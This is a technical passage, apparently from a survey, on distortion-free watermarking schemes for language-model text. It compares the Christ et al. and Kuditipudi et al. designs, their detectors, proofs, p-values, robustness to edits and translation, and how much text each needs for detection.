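A second version of the scheme renews the seed throughout the answer. The software writes a first block of bits with ordinary randomness and uses it as the seed for the second block, which becomes the seed for the third, and so on. A block of $\ell$ bits ends when its empirical entropy reaches $(2/\ln 2)\lambda\sqrt{\ell}$. The detector needs only two consecutive intact blocks to find the watermark. Inserting a word into a block can remove the watermark from the rest of that block and all of the next, but not from later blocks.

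Christ and colleagues prove that this version catches any unbroken excerpt of $L$ bits with at least

$$\frac{8}{\ln 2}\,\lambda\sqrt{L} \approx 11.5\,\lambda\sqrt{L}$$

bits of empirical entropy. The constant is twice as large because the excerpt may begin in the middle of a block and must still contain two complete ones. The detector now has to guess where the seed starts, where it ends and where the next block ends. A text of 500 tokens has about 100 billion such combinations.

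The preprint's pseudocode contains a mistake that would prevent detection from an excerpt. The software computes each number from the bit's position in the whole answer, but a detector given only an excerpt lacks that position. The version published in 2024 uses the position within the block instead. Its printed algorithms still differ by one, because the software numbers the first bit after a seed as 1 and the detector numbers it as 0, so an implementer has to align them.

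### Corrections and implementations

The preprint contains no experiments. Christ, Gunn and Zamir later measured the empirical entropy of answers from popular models and found that it grows in proportion to length. This measurement tests their assumption about text, but not the detector. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) notes that they did not develop practical algorithms for real language models. It also describes a later theoretical design by Christ and Gunn based on pseudorandom codes.

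Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, set out to correct a flaw in the detector of Christ et al. They replace its threshold with a p-value. For each possible seed, their detector computes the exact probability that chance would give so high a score, using the same Gamma distribution as for Aaronson's scheme. It takes the smallest of these values, $p_{\min}$, and corrects for having tried $n$ seeds:

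$$\text{p-value} = 1 - (1-p_{\min})^{n}.$$

The original proof of soundness already allows for the search over seeds, so the original detector was sound, but it was far too strict for texts of ordinary length. In an essay of 500 tokens with 2 bits of entropy each, a 128-bit seed occupies the first 64 tokens, and the rest would score about seven standard deviations above chance on average. The essay would fall far below the original threshold of 128 standard deviations, yet its p-value would be about 3 in 100 million even after correcting for the 8,500 seeds tried.

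Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues estimate that using a seed raises the number of watermarked tokens the detector needs by a factor of about 1.4, because the detector has to search for the seed. They estimate that converting tokens to bits raises the number by a factor of about 17, because a token's 17 bits share the entropy of one choice but each bit adds its own noise to the score.

They also object to the proof of Theorem 5, arguing that the score of a watermarked bit is not a constant plus an exponential variable. They are right about the score before the software has chosen the bit, but the proof fixes the bit first, and the score then does have that form.

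To stop one deleted word from ruining the watermark in the rest of the text, they also compute each number from the seed and the last five or so tokens instead of the seed and the position. This brings back the problem of repeated contexts within an answer, and the original proof of undetectability no longer applies.

Their scheme can also hide a short message, such as the version of the model, by shifting the range of numbers for which the software writes a 1. In 10,000 simulated texts for each length, the detector recovered a one-bit message without error from 6 tokens and a four-bit message from 20. The simulated texts were strings of bits with randomly chosen probabilities, not the output of a language model. If those probabilities were uniform between 0 and 1, each token had about 12 bits of entropy, as much as a choice among 5,000 equally likely tokens. Real text has less entropy per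 token, so it would need to be much longer.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) shows how to embed a message in a watermark while keeping it undetectable. The method works with any undetectable scheme that watermarks text in blocks. It uses two keys for each bit of the message, one for 0 and one for 1. For each block, the software picks a random position in the message and uses the key for the bit at that position. A ten-bit user number would need 20 keys, and the detector tries them all. The proof assumes that the provider can make the model continue from a given opening.

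*MARKMYWORDS* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) tested the bit-by-bit rule on real models, but replaced the entropy-based seed with a fixed number of preceding tokens, because a detector for the original scheme would have to try every possible seed length. Its tests therefore measure how well the sampling rule works but do not measure undetectability. On Llama 2, the bit-by-bit rule did worse than green lists and Gumbel sampling, the two best schemes.

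Piet and colleagues shortened the codes with a Huffman code, which gives common tokens fewer bits. They built it from word frequencies in a large collection of ordinary text, so the software and the detector can share it. Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues had ruled out a Huffman code because the detector does not know the model's probabilities, but this one does not depend on them.

Piet and colleagues also question whether watermarks in prose need to be undetectable. In their tests, green lists with well-chosen settings lowered the quality of prose by no more than 1% and needed fewer tokens for detection than the other schemes at most temperatures. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, graded the texts, so the test could easily have missed subtle losses in quality.

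Their results on code favour the stricter requirement. Llama 3 8B passed 17.5% of programming tests without a watermark, 11% with green lists and 11.5% with Gumbel sampling. Repeated contexts may explain the lower score with Gumbel sampling, since this version used only three tokens of context. The only schemes that matched the unwatermarked model used a fixed list of more than 16 random numbers instead of the context.

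## Kuditipudi et al.: a long shared key and alignment by edit distance

The fixed list of random numbers in those coding tests comes from the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues. The provider and the detector share a long list of these numbers, called the key sequence. The software chooses each token using an entry determined by the token's position, not its context. Replacing a word therefore doesn't change the numbers used for later words. Inserting or deleting a word shifts all later tokens relative to the list, so the detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the list.

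### An example with two tokens

Kuditipudi and colleagues introduce the design with a model that has only two tokens, 0 and 1. The key sequence is a list of numbers $\xi_1, \xi_2, \dots, \xi_n$, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At position $i$, the software writes 0 if $\xi_i$ is at most the model's probability of a 0, and 1 otherwise. This is the biased coin from Wang's lecture, so each token keeps the probability the model gave it.

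Low key numbers tend to produce a 0 and high ones a 1. The detector therefore adds up the distances between the tokens and their key numbers:

$$d(y,\xi) = \sum_i |y_i - \xi_i|.$$

This sum is an alignment cost, which is unusually small for watermarked text.

| Position | Key number | Probability of a 0 | Token written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.19 |
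| 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |

The total is 1.40, compared with an average of 2.5 for five tokens unrelated to the key. A watermarked token that had probability $p$ adds $p/2$ to the total on average, while an unrelated token adds 1/2, so unlikely tokens provide the most evidence, as in Aaronson's scheme.

### Random offsets and the search for an alignment

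If every answer began at $\xi_1$, the same prompt would always give the same answer. The provider could start each answer where the last one stopped, but would then have to keep track of its position in the key, and a key of $n$ entries would be used up after $n/m$ answers of $m$ tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead start each answer at a random entry and return to the beginning of the key after the last entry.

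The detector isn't given the starting point in the key, so it tries all of them. It would have to do this even if it were given the starting point, because people often publish excerpts. Suppose someone deletes the first token of the example, leaving 1, 0, 1, 0. The total mismatch between this text and the first four key numbers is 2.90, which is worse than the chance average of 2. The mismatch with the second to fifth key numbers is only 1.28.

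In general, the detector compares every block of $k$ consecutive tokens in the text with the $k$ key entries starting at each of the $n$ key positions, and keeps the lowest cost. A single well-preserved block inside a long human-written text can be enough to reveal the watermark.

The lowest of so many costs will look good even for unrelated text, and there is no simple formula for how good. The detector therefore draws $T$ fresh random keys and repeats the whole search with each. If $\phi$ is the lowest cost under the true key and $\phi_t$ the lowest under fresh key $t$, then

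$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi_t \le \phi\}}{T+1}.$$

If the text is unrelated to the true key, that key is just another random key and is equally likely to have any rank among the $T+1$ keys. The p-value is therefore valid for any text, however repetitive, and for any alignment cost. *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2024) gives conditions under which the test also rarely misses watermarked text, and extends it to find which passages are watermarked. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) builds on the same result.

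The drawback is that the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(T+1)$. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a teacher might penalise a student only if the p-value is below one in a billion. With this test, the teacher would need a billion fresh keys.

Kuditipudi et al. used a shortcut to compute p-values in most of their experiments. They scored 5,000 human-written texts once each, with a fresh key for each text, and compared the score of every watermarked text with these scores. A p-value from this method is valid only for texts like those in the reference collection. The printed pseudocode for the shortcut also has its inequality reversed, so copying it would give p-values near 1 for watermarked text.

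### Two sampling rules for a full vocabulary

Kuditipudi and colleagues give two ways to extend the example to a real vocabulary. Inverse transform sampling (ITS) still uses one number $u$ per position but adds a random shuffle of the vocabulary to the key. The software divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, in shuffled order, with each segment as long as the token's probability. It then picks the token whose segment contains $u$.

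Suppose the shuffled order is "windy", "grey", "overcast", with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The segments then end at 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and a key number of 0.85 gives "overcast". Each token keeps its probability under any shuffle, because the chance that a uniform number lands in a segment equals the segment's length.

The detector does not know how long the segments were, but it does know the order. It assigns the first token in the order the value 0, the last the value 1, and the others evenly spaced values in between. If $\eta(y_i)$ is the value for token $y_i$, the alignment cost is

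$$d(y,u) = \sum_i |u_i - \eta(y_i)|.$$

"Overcast" is last in the order, so its distance from the key number is $|0.85 - 1| = 0.15$. For a large vocabulary, text written without the key averages 1/3 per token. The paper's proofs assume a new shuffle at every position, but the experiments use a single shuffle for the whole key to save time and memory. The token probabilities and p-values remain correct, but the bounds on detection no longer strictly apply.

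The other version, EXP, applies Gumbel sampling to the key sequence. Each entry of the key holds a separate number for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the largest $r^{1/p}$, as in Aaronson's scheme. The alignment cost is Aaronson's score with its sign reversed:

$$d(y,r) = \sum_i \ln(1-r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the number that the matching key entry holds for token $y_i$. An EXP key is much larger than an ITS key. With 256 entries and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 12.8 million numbers, while ITS needs 256 numbers and one shuffle. A provider need not store them all, however, since software can generate the sequence from a short secret key, as Piet and colleagues do.

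### Insertions and deletions

Trying every offset is enough when someone crops a text, but not when they delete a word in the middle. The tokens before the deletion then match one offset and the tokens after it match another. ITS-edit and EXP-edit allow the alignment to skip tokens or key entries, at a penalty $g$ for each skip. This is a form of the Levenshtein or edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another. If $d_0$ is the ordinary cost of matching one token with one key entry, and $y_{2:}$ means everything in $y$ after its first token, the new cost is

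$$d_g(y,\xi) = \min\begin{cases} d_g(y_{2:},\,\xi_{2:}) + d_0(y_1,\xi_1)\\ d_g(y,\,\xi_{2:}) + g\\ d_g(y_{2:},\,\xi) + g.\end{cases}$$

The top line matches the next token with the next key entry. The middle line skips a key entry, as if someone had deleted its token, and the bottom line skips a token, as if someone had inserted it. When either sequence runs out, each item left in the other adds $g$ to the edit distance. The detector computes the edit distance for every pair of remaining sequences and stores it in a table, so it can find the best alignment of two blocks of length $k$ in about $k^2$ steps.

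If someone deletes the third token of the two-token example, the text becomes 0, 1, 1, 0. Without skips, its best alignment totals 1.52. With $g = 0.4$, the detector can skip the key number 0.45 and match the third token of the edited text with 0.66. It also has to skip the last token, because it compares blocks of equal length. The total is $0.12 + 0.19 + 0.34 + 0.8 = 1.45$. The gain is small because little text follows the deletion. In a longer text, nearly all the later tokens would match their key entries again.

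*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* criticises the equal-length requirement, which can disrupt the alignment of edited text, and drops this requirement in its own detector.

A low penalty makes the detector more tolerant of edits, but it also allows better chance alignments with unrelated text. After some tuning, Kuditipudi and colleagues chose 0.4 for ITS-edit and 0 for EXP-edit. Even at 0, a skip in EXP-edit gives up the reduction in total cost that a match would bring, because every match has a negative cost.

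The method assumes that an edit changes only nearby tokens. This is usually true of English, although a tokenizer can split even unedited text into different tokens from those the model generated. According to *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026), the assumption fails for models that write DNA, because an edit can change so many later tokens that no sequence survives for the detector to align.

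### What the key length guarantees

If a text has no more tokens than the key has entries, the software never uses an entry twice. It then samples each token with exactly the model's probability given the text so far, so the scheme is distortion-free for one text. Repeated contexts do not cause distortion, because the key's numbers do not depend on the context. Alpaca's lists, which degenerated under EXP-hash, therefore follow the model's ordinary distribution under EXP if they are no longer than the key.

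Several answers may use the same part of the key. Two answers of $m$ tokens share at least one entry if their starting points are fewer than $m$ entries apart, which has probability $(2m-1)/n$. With $T$ answers there are $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the probability that any two overlap is less than $mT^2/n$. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the distortion over $T$ queries is negligible if $n$ grows faster than $mT^2$. ($T$ here is the number of queries, not of fresh keys.)

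For ten answers of 100 tokens, $mT^2$ is 10,000. Kuditipudi et al. use a key of 10,000 entries to illustrate the detector's running time. With that key, the chance that some of the ten answers overlap would still be about 60%. A key of a million entries would reduce it to below 1%. A service that gives a million answers of 100 tokens would need a key much longer than $10^{14}$ entries to make overlaps unlikely.

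Kuditipudi et al. recommend a key of only 256 entries for practical use, because they saw no effect on quality even in texts longer than the key. With such a key, two answers of 100 tokens use overlapping parts of it 78% of the time. If a thousand users send the same prompt, they receive at most 256 different answers. This is far more variety than Gumbel sampling with hashed contexts allows, but far less than ordinary sampling does.

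*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) calls distortion-freeness significantly weaker than Christ et al.'s undetectability. Christ et al.'s detector does not need more computation as the number of answers grows.

### Watermark potential and the bounds on detection

Kuditipudi and colleagues measure how easy a text is to watermark by its watermark potential,

$$\alpha(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid y_1 \dots y_{i-1}),$$

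which is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It is 0 if every token was certain and approaches 1 if every token was very unlikely. Averaged over draws, it is 0.5 for two equally good synonyms, 0.39 for "grey" or "overcast" and 0.02 for "Obama" or one other token.

Lemma 2.2 in the paper shows that no distortion-free watermark can be reliable on text with low potential. Let $\mathcal V_c$ be the set of texts in which every token had a probability of at least $e^{-c/2}$. For any detector,

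$$\Pr[\text{miss}] + \Pr[\text{false positive}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-c\,m\,\alpha(Y)}\,\mathbf 1\{Y \in \mathcal V_c\}\big].$$

The proof considers one answer drawn with the watermark and another drawn independently without it. A detector cannot distinguish the two when they are identical, so its two error rates add up to at least the probability of a match. The rest of the proof expresses this probability in terms of $\alpha$. The paper states the bound for every positive $c$, but the last step requires $c \ge 2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, and for smaller values the bound can fail.

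Suppose a text consists of 100 choices like the one after "Barack". Two independent versions of it are identical with probability 0.14, so the detector's error rates add up to at least 14%, however long the key is.

Lemma 2.8 gives a guarantee in the other direction, for EXP and unedited text. To make the proof simpler, it uses the cost $-\sum_i \ln r_i$ instead of Aaronson's score. An unrelated token then costs 1 on average and a watermarked token costs $p$, so a text of $m$ tokens costs $m\alpha$ less than chance. The probability that a fresh key $\xi'$ fits the text at least as well as the true key $\xi$ satisfies

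$$\Pr\big[\phi(Y,\xi') \le \phi(Y,\xi) \mid Y\big] \;\le\; 2n\exp\!\big(-\min\{m\alpha^2/8,\; m\alpha/4\}\big).$$

Since $\alpha$ is at most 1, the first term in the minimum is always smaller, and the bound is $2n\,e^{-m\alpha^2/8}$. It shrinks exponentially with the length of the text but grows only in proportion to the length of the key. The exponent depends on the square of the potential, so a text with half the potential has to be four times as long to give the same bound.

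The corresponding bound for ITS has 288 in place of 8, which makes it useless for texts of ordinary length. The bound also extends to edited text. If someone replaces a share $s$ of the tokens, the effective potential falls to almost exactly $(1-s)\alpha$. By this bound, if half the tokens are replaced, the detector again needs four times as much text.

The theory is much weaker for insertions and deletions. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove a bound for ITS-edit, but acknowledge that it becomes vacuous at quite low rates of editing. The bound also requires a penalty above 0.5, whereas they found that lower penalties worked better. They prove no such bound for EXP-edit, their most robust detector, so the evidence that it survives edits is experimental.

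### The cost of the search

A text of $m$ tokens has about $m$ blocks. The detector compares each block with $n$ positions in the key, and each comparison takes about $k^2$ steps, so detection takes on the order of $mnk^2$ steps. Without the edit distance, a comparison takes only $k$ steps.

Kuditipudi and colleagues timed one search over 100 tokens and a key of 10,000 entries on an Apple M2 laptop. It took 0.004 seconds for ITS, 0.60 for ITS-edit, 2.20 for EXP and 3.21 for EXP-edit. Computing a p-value with 999 fresh keys requires a thousand such searches, which would take almost an hour with EXP-edit. With a key of $10^{14}$ entries, a single EXP-edit search on the same laptop would take about a thousand years.

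Kuditipudi et al. recommend EXP-edit where robustness matters most, such as when checking homework, and ITS for removing machine-written text from large training datasets. ITS detection amounts to finding the stored vector that best matches a given one, which vector databases already do quickly.

Schemes based on context avoid the search but must trade distortion against robustness. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that, for ten Alpaca answers of 100 tokens, a context would need to be about ten tokens long to make repeats unlikely. Someone could then remove the watermark by replacing one token in ten. The researchers leave open whether a scheme could combine fast detection, robustness and low distortion.

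A provider can also combine two watermarks by biasing the probabilities with green lists, then using the key sequence to sample from the biased probabilities. Either detector works on the resulting text. The fast green-list test could screen a large collection, and the slower alignment could check edited texts. The green lists would still distort the output.

### Editing and translation tests on OPT and LLaMA

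The main experiments, from 2023, used OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to continue news articles, with a key of 256 entries and 500 texts per setting. The paper reports median p-values, so when it describes a watermark as reliably detectable at $p \le 0.01$, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches at least half of the texts.

EXP needed between a third and a half as many tokens as ITS to reach the same p-value. When the key was lengthened from 64 to 4,096 entries, EXP needed only 4 to 8 more tokens, and ITS 10 to 20 more. The bound in Lemma 2.8 allows for almost 100 extra tokens at LLaMA's average potential, so it greatly overstates how many more tokens a long key requires.

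To test robustness, Kuditipudi and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted tokens at random. For 35-token texts, the median p-value for EXP-edit stayed at or below 0.01 even after they edited 40–50% of the tokens. Plain EXP tolerated substitutions about equally well but tolerated insertions and deletions far less well.

A student trying to escape detection would make quite different edits from these. The replacement tokens were chosen at random from the whole vocabulary, so the edited texts would have been gibberish. In the deletion test, the software first generated extra text so that the detector still had 35 tokens to examine after the deletions. The experiment shows that the alignment works, but a person who rewrites a paragraph may change its tokens in ways that are harder for the detector to handle.

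Kuditipudi et al. tested a more realistic attack by using machine translation to turn the texts into French or Russian and back into English. After the French round trip, EXP did about as well as EXP-edit, because large pieces of the original wording often survived. In one printed example, the translation dropped a whole sentence, but the first 50 tokens of the result still had a p-value of at most 0.0002, about the lowest the test could give.

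Translation through Russian removed more of the signal. Only EXP-edit could reliably detect the watermark at $p < 0.05$, and longer texts did not help plain EXP or green lists. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked only a few translations for whether they kept the meaning, and warn that other paraphrasing tools might remove the watermark much more effectively. In a later summary, they suggest an easier way to evade detection: have the model write in a foreign language, then translate the answer once.

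### Why Alpaca's answers were harder to detect

The results were much worse for the instruction-following Alpaca-7B. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave it 200 instructions and allowed up to 200 tokens per answer. The median answer had about 100 tokens, almost three times the length of the texts in the editing test. Even without any editing, EXP-edit detected only about 25% of the answers at $p \le 0.01$.

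The difference in watermark potential explains most of this drop. The table's third column gives the length at which the bound in Lemma 2.8 falls to 0.01 with a key of 256 entries. The last column is based on the observation that Alpaca's answers tended to have p-values near zero once the potential summed over their tokens exceeded about 60.

| Model | Average potential per token | Tokens needed by the bound | Tokens for a total potential of 60 |
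|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.67 | 194 | 90 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.59 | 250 | 102 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.28 | 1,107 | 215 |

The bound requires far more text than the experiments did, but it is still useful for comparing models. By this measure, Alpaca needs more than four times as many tokens as LLaMA. An average Alpaca answer could not reach a total potential of 60 within the 200-token limit.

Green lists with $\delta = 2$ detected noticeably more of Alpaca's answers than EXP-edit. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute this largely to the bias, which makes the model choose less predictable tokens and so raises the watermark potential. A distortion-free scheme is limited to the uncertainty the model already has.

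### Later findings on key length, speed and scale

In later tests on chat models, Piet and colleagues found that longer keys barely improved the quality of prose but made the watermark harder to detect and easier to remove, so they recommend a key of only four entries. Such a short key gives up most of what the design was meant to provide, because the exact guarantee covers only the first four tokens of an answer and a prompt can have at most four different answers. Code needed longer keys, but the most efficient of the schemes that preserved its quality produced a detectable watermark in only 28% of programs at temperature 1 and failed at lower temperatures.

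Piet and colleagues also found that detection needed 20 to 200 more tokens, depending on the temperature, with key sequences than with random numbers based on context. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a longer key sequence gives more varied and better text but makes detection slower and weaker.

The two groups disagree about the edit distance. Piet and colleagues found that it made the watermark more robust with keys shorter than 32 entries, but with keys longer than 8 it at least doubled the text needed for detection. They advise against it for models with low entropy, such as Llama 2 chat. But they tested it with green lists rather than Gumbel sampling, so their result does not directly contradict the tests of EXP-edit. *TTMark* (2026), a newer distortion-free scheme that marks tokens in pairs, still uses dynamic programming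 to skip tokens when it checks edited text.

Detection has become much faster. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* reports that the original EXP detector took 49,025 seconds, or almost 14 hours, on a text of 256 tokens. A faster implementation of the same method took 34 minutes, and the paper's own detector took 8 seconds. This detector finds the best path through the whole key in a single calculation instead of starting again at every position, so its running time grows as $mn$ rather than $mnk^2$.

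The same paper also offers a way to get more varied answers. After each token, the software moves forward through the key by a random number of entries between 1 and $d$. Setting $d = 1$ gives the original scheme. With $d = 2$, the number of possible paths doubles at every token, so a repeated prompt can produce more than $n$ answers. However, the watermark becomes slightly harder to detect in short texts. The answers still draw on the same short key, and the paper's proof of undetectability covers only a separate theoretical construction.

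## How much text each detector needs

The original results don't show which of the four detectors needs the least text, because the groups that tested their schemes used different texts and false positive rates, and Christ and colleagues presented theirs without experiments. An artificial text makes the comparison fairer. Suppose every token is a choice between two equally likely options, so it has 1 bit of entropy, and the provider accepts a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the normal tail beyond four standard deviations.

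### Two equally likely options at every step

When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, green lists with $\gamma = 0.5$ give both the same colour half the time, and the choice then provides no evidence of a watermark. When the colours differ, a bonus of $\delta = 2$ raises the probability of picking the green token to 0.88. The average chance of a green token is therefore $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.69$, which is 0.19 above chance. After $T$ tokens the average surplus is $0.19\,T$ and the standard deviation under chance is $0.5\sqrt{T}$, so the average text reaches four standard deviations at about 110 tokens. Raising $\delta$ to 4 lowers this to 69 tokens, but no bonus can bring it below 64 while half of all choices are between tokens of the same colour.

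In Gumbel sampling, each watermarked token scores 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for unrelated text. The average watermarked text reaches the threshold calculated from the exact Gamma distribution at 84 tokens.

The EXP detector of Kuditipudi and colleagues uses the same score but tries every starting point in the key. With 256 entries, an unrelated text has 256 chances to score high enough to be flagged. By the union bound, the chance of any of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the detector can keep the same overall false positive rate by allowing each starting point a rate of about 1 in 8 million. This raises the required length to about 140 tokens.

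Under the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, the average text reaches the detection threshold at about 1,400 tokens, assuming a 128-bit seed and a threshold set for 3 false positives in 100,000. It takes this many because the first 128 tokens carry no watermark, each later token's single bit of entropy is spread over a 17-bit code, and the detector has to allow for all the seeds it tries.

At these typical lengths, a detector catches about half of the watermarked texts. To catch 99%, green lists need about 260 tokens and Gumbel sampling about 190. The table compares the typical lengths with those that follow from the proved bounds. Its last two columns repeat the calculation for a text in which the model is certain of four tokens in five.

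| Scheme | Typical | From proved bound | Typical, one choice in five | From proved bound, one choice in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 2$ | 110 | 210 | 2,760 | 5,260 |
| Gumbel sampling | 84 | 102 | 1,700 | 2,110 |
| EXP, 256 starting points | 140 | 530 | 2,830 | 13,300 |
| Seed from the opening of the answer | 1,400 | 10 million | 38,000 | 300 million |

For green lists, the spike-entropy theorem of Kirchenbauer and colleagues guarantees an average green share of only 0.64, while the true average is 0.69. For Gumbel sampling, the entropy bound guarantees an average score of 1.45 instead of 1.5. Both bounds apply to averages, so they still leave about half the texts below the threshold.

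Lemma 2.8 of Kuditipudi et al. bounds the p-value itself. This text has a watermark potential of 0.5, so the bound for $m$ tokens is $2 \times 256 \times e^{-m/32}$, which falls to 3 in 100,000 at about 530 tokens. The typical length needed with the lemma's own statistic, $-\sum \ln r$, would be only about 70 tokens, so the bound overstates the need more than sevenfold. The lemma also assumes a key at least as long as the text. Using a key of that length raises the figure from 530 to about 560 tokens, and from 13,300 to about 16,600 in the sparser text.

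The theorem of Christ and colleagues covers nearly every text, not just half of them, but its constants are far larger. A text of $m$ tokens has $L = 17m$ bits, and the security parameter $\lambda$ has to satisfy two conditions at once:

$$L\left(\tfrac45\right)^{\lambda} \le 0.00003 \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \ge 5.77\,\lambda\sqrt{17m}.$$

The smallest solution has $\lambda = 132$ and about 10 million tokens. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, each with a one-bit code, the guarantee would begin at about 360,000 tokens. The gap between 10 million and 1,400 comes from the proof's very strict threshold.

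### Code, factual answers and short replies

When four in five tokens are certain, green lists need 25 times as much text as when none are. The average signal per token falls to a fifth, but the certain tokens still add noise, and the required length grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. Gumbel sampling needs 20 times as much text, because the Gamma distribution of its score gets closer to normal as the text gets longer.

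A detector that could ignore the tokens the model was certain of would need only five times as much text. SWEET and EWD, two relatives of the green-list scheme, try to approach this by skipping low-entropy tokens or giving them less weight. But Park and colleagues point out that both have to run a language model during detection to estimate the entropy.

A 100-token reply with 20 real choices scores 110 on average under Gumbel sampling, while unrelated text of the same length scores 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold for 3 false positives in 100,000 is about 145, so the detector catches roughly one such reply in a thousand. To catch half of them, the provider would have to accept a false positive rate of about one in six. At the original rate of 3 in 100,000, the detector catches about 3% of 500-token programs with the same share of real choices.

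Short factual answers are even harder to detect. If the model is certain that the capital of Germany is Berlin, the answer scores no higher than chance, whatever the key. With green lists at $\gamma = 0.5$, a detector that uses exact probabilities cannot flag text of fewer than 15 tokens at this false positive rate, because 14 green tokens in a row occur by chance about 6 times in 100,000.

A detector can combine evidence from several texts. Seventeen 100-token replies from the same person add up to the 1,700 tokens in the table, provided they don't repeat each other and all came from the model. A teacher is therefore more likely to detect a watermark in a term's worth of short homework than in a single paragraph.

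The two artificial texts have watermark potentials of 0.5 and 0.1, and the average for Alpaca's answers, 0.28, lies between them.

### What a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 means

A provider can arrive at such a figure in several ways, and the resulting claims differ in strength.

The normal approximation is the weakest basis for estimating how much text a detector needs. For Gumbel sampling on the artificial text, 64 tokens appear to be enough under this approximation. But at that length, a threshold four standard deviations above the mean flags about 22 unrelated texts in 100,000, seven times the rate the approximation predicts. Fernandez and colleagues found that detectors using the approximation would need a context much longer than eight tokens to give reliable p-values, and a context that long makes a watermark easy to remove.

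The exact binomial and Gamma distributions correct the shape of the tail. They still assume that every token in unrelated text gets an independent colour or number, which is false when phrases repeat.

Scoring the text again with fresh random keys requires no such assumption, but the detector needs at least 33,333 keys to report a p-value as low as 3 in 100,000. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured 2.2 seconds on their laptop for one EXP search over 100 tokens and a key of 10,000 entries. At that speed, 33,333 searches would take about 20 hours.

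Christ and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is negligible in the security parameter $\lambda$. This describes how the rate falls as $\lambda$ grows, but bounding it for a particular detector also requires the constants. Their explicit bound, $L(4/5)^\lambda$, supplies them.

In all these calculations, the text is fixed and the key is random, but a provider usually keeps one key for a long time. If an old speech or a standard contract happens to score highly under that key, the detector will flag it every time, so repeating the test won't reveal the mistake. A provider can reduce this risk by testing a key on a large collection of human text before using it.

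Benchmarks often use a threshold that flags a set share of sample texts, instead of deriving one from theory. Park and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of human-written continuations, using 500 for each combination of language and subject. They caution that the false positive rate may differ for other human writing.

### Repeated phrases

Schemes that use the context give a repeated phrase the same colours or numbers every time. Suppose a person writes a list of 256 tokens in which a line break followed by a dash occurs 100 times. Under a green-list detector with $\gamma = 0.25$ and one token of context, the dash after a line break is green for a quarter of all keys. With one of those keys, the list has 100 green dashes and about 39 other green tokens, when the expected total is 64. Its score is $z = 10.8$, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark under both the normal and the exact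 binomial calculation.

Fernandez and colleagues found an extreme case in Wikipedia, where an article about a genus of insects contained a long run of repeated line breaks. Their detector gave this unmarked text a p-value of $10^{-21}$, even with two tokens of context.

Using fresh random keys avoids the error because the repeated dash is also green under about a quarter of them, so the list's p-value stays high. Christ and colleagues avoid it with a function that takes the position as well as the seed, so a repeated phrase gets new numbers each time.

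For the other detectors, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed counting each repeated sequence once. Later copies count as neither green nor red and do not add to the length $T$. This can also make the detector more sensitive to watermarked text, because a model often repeats phrases when few continuations are likely, and counting those tokens again would mostly add noise.

Fernandez and colleagues compared two versions of the remedy. The stricter version skips a token if its context has occurred before. The looser version skips it only if the same token has already followed that context. If a text contains "cold and grey" and later "cold and overcast", and the context is two tokens long, the stricter version counts "grey" but skips "overcast", while the looser version counts both. Fernandez and colleagues preferred the looser version because it keeps more evidence and also works for a fixed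 green list, which has no context. But a provider who leaves tokens unmarked after a repeated context, as in repeated-context masking, should use the stricter version, because "overcast" would then carry no watermark.

The lengths in the table therefore include only the tokens that the detector counts. If a third of an essay consists of repeated sequences, a detector that needs 110 tokens needs an essay of about 165 tokens.

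### Better scores for the same watermark

Gumbel sampling needs 84 tokens with Aaronson's score, which is not the best score for the artificial text. When the software picks a token that had probability 1/2, the token's number $r$ has density $2r$ instead of the uniform density of 1. By a standard result in statistics, the most powerful test adds up the logarithm of the ratio of these densities, $\ln(2r)$, over the tokens. With this score, the average text reaches the threshold at 43 tokens, about half as many.

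Aaronson's score does worse here because it gives most weight to numbers very close to 1, which are typical of unlikely tokens, and this text contains no unlikely tokens. Real text does, which may be why Kuditipudi and colleagues found that Aaronson's score worked better in their experiments than the $\ln r$ they had used in their proofs. When only one token in five is a real choice, detection takes about 1,200 tokens using the sum of the numbers $r$, compared with 1,700 using Aaronson's score.

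The best score thus depends on probabilities that the detector doesn't know. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a minimax problem. It specifies a class of possible probability distributions and looks for the score with the best worst-case performance in that class. If no token may have a probability above 1/2, for example, the worst case is two equally likely options, and the best score is again $\ln(2r)$. The paper derives minimax scores for Gumbel sampling and inverse transform sampling. In its tests, they matched or outperformed existing scores.

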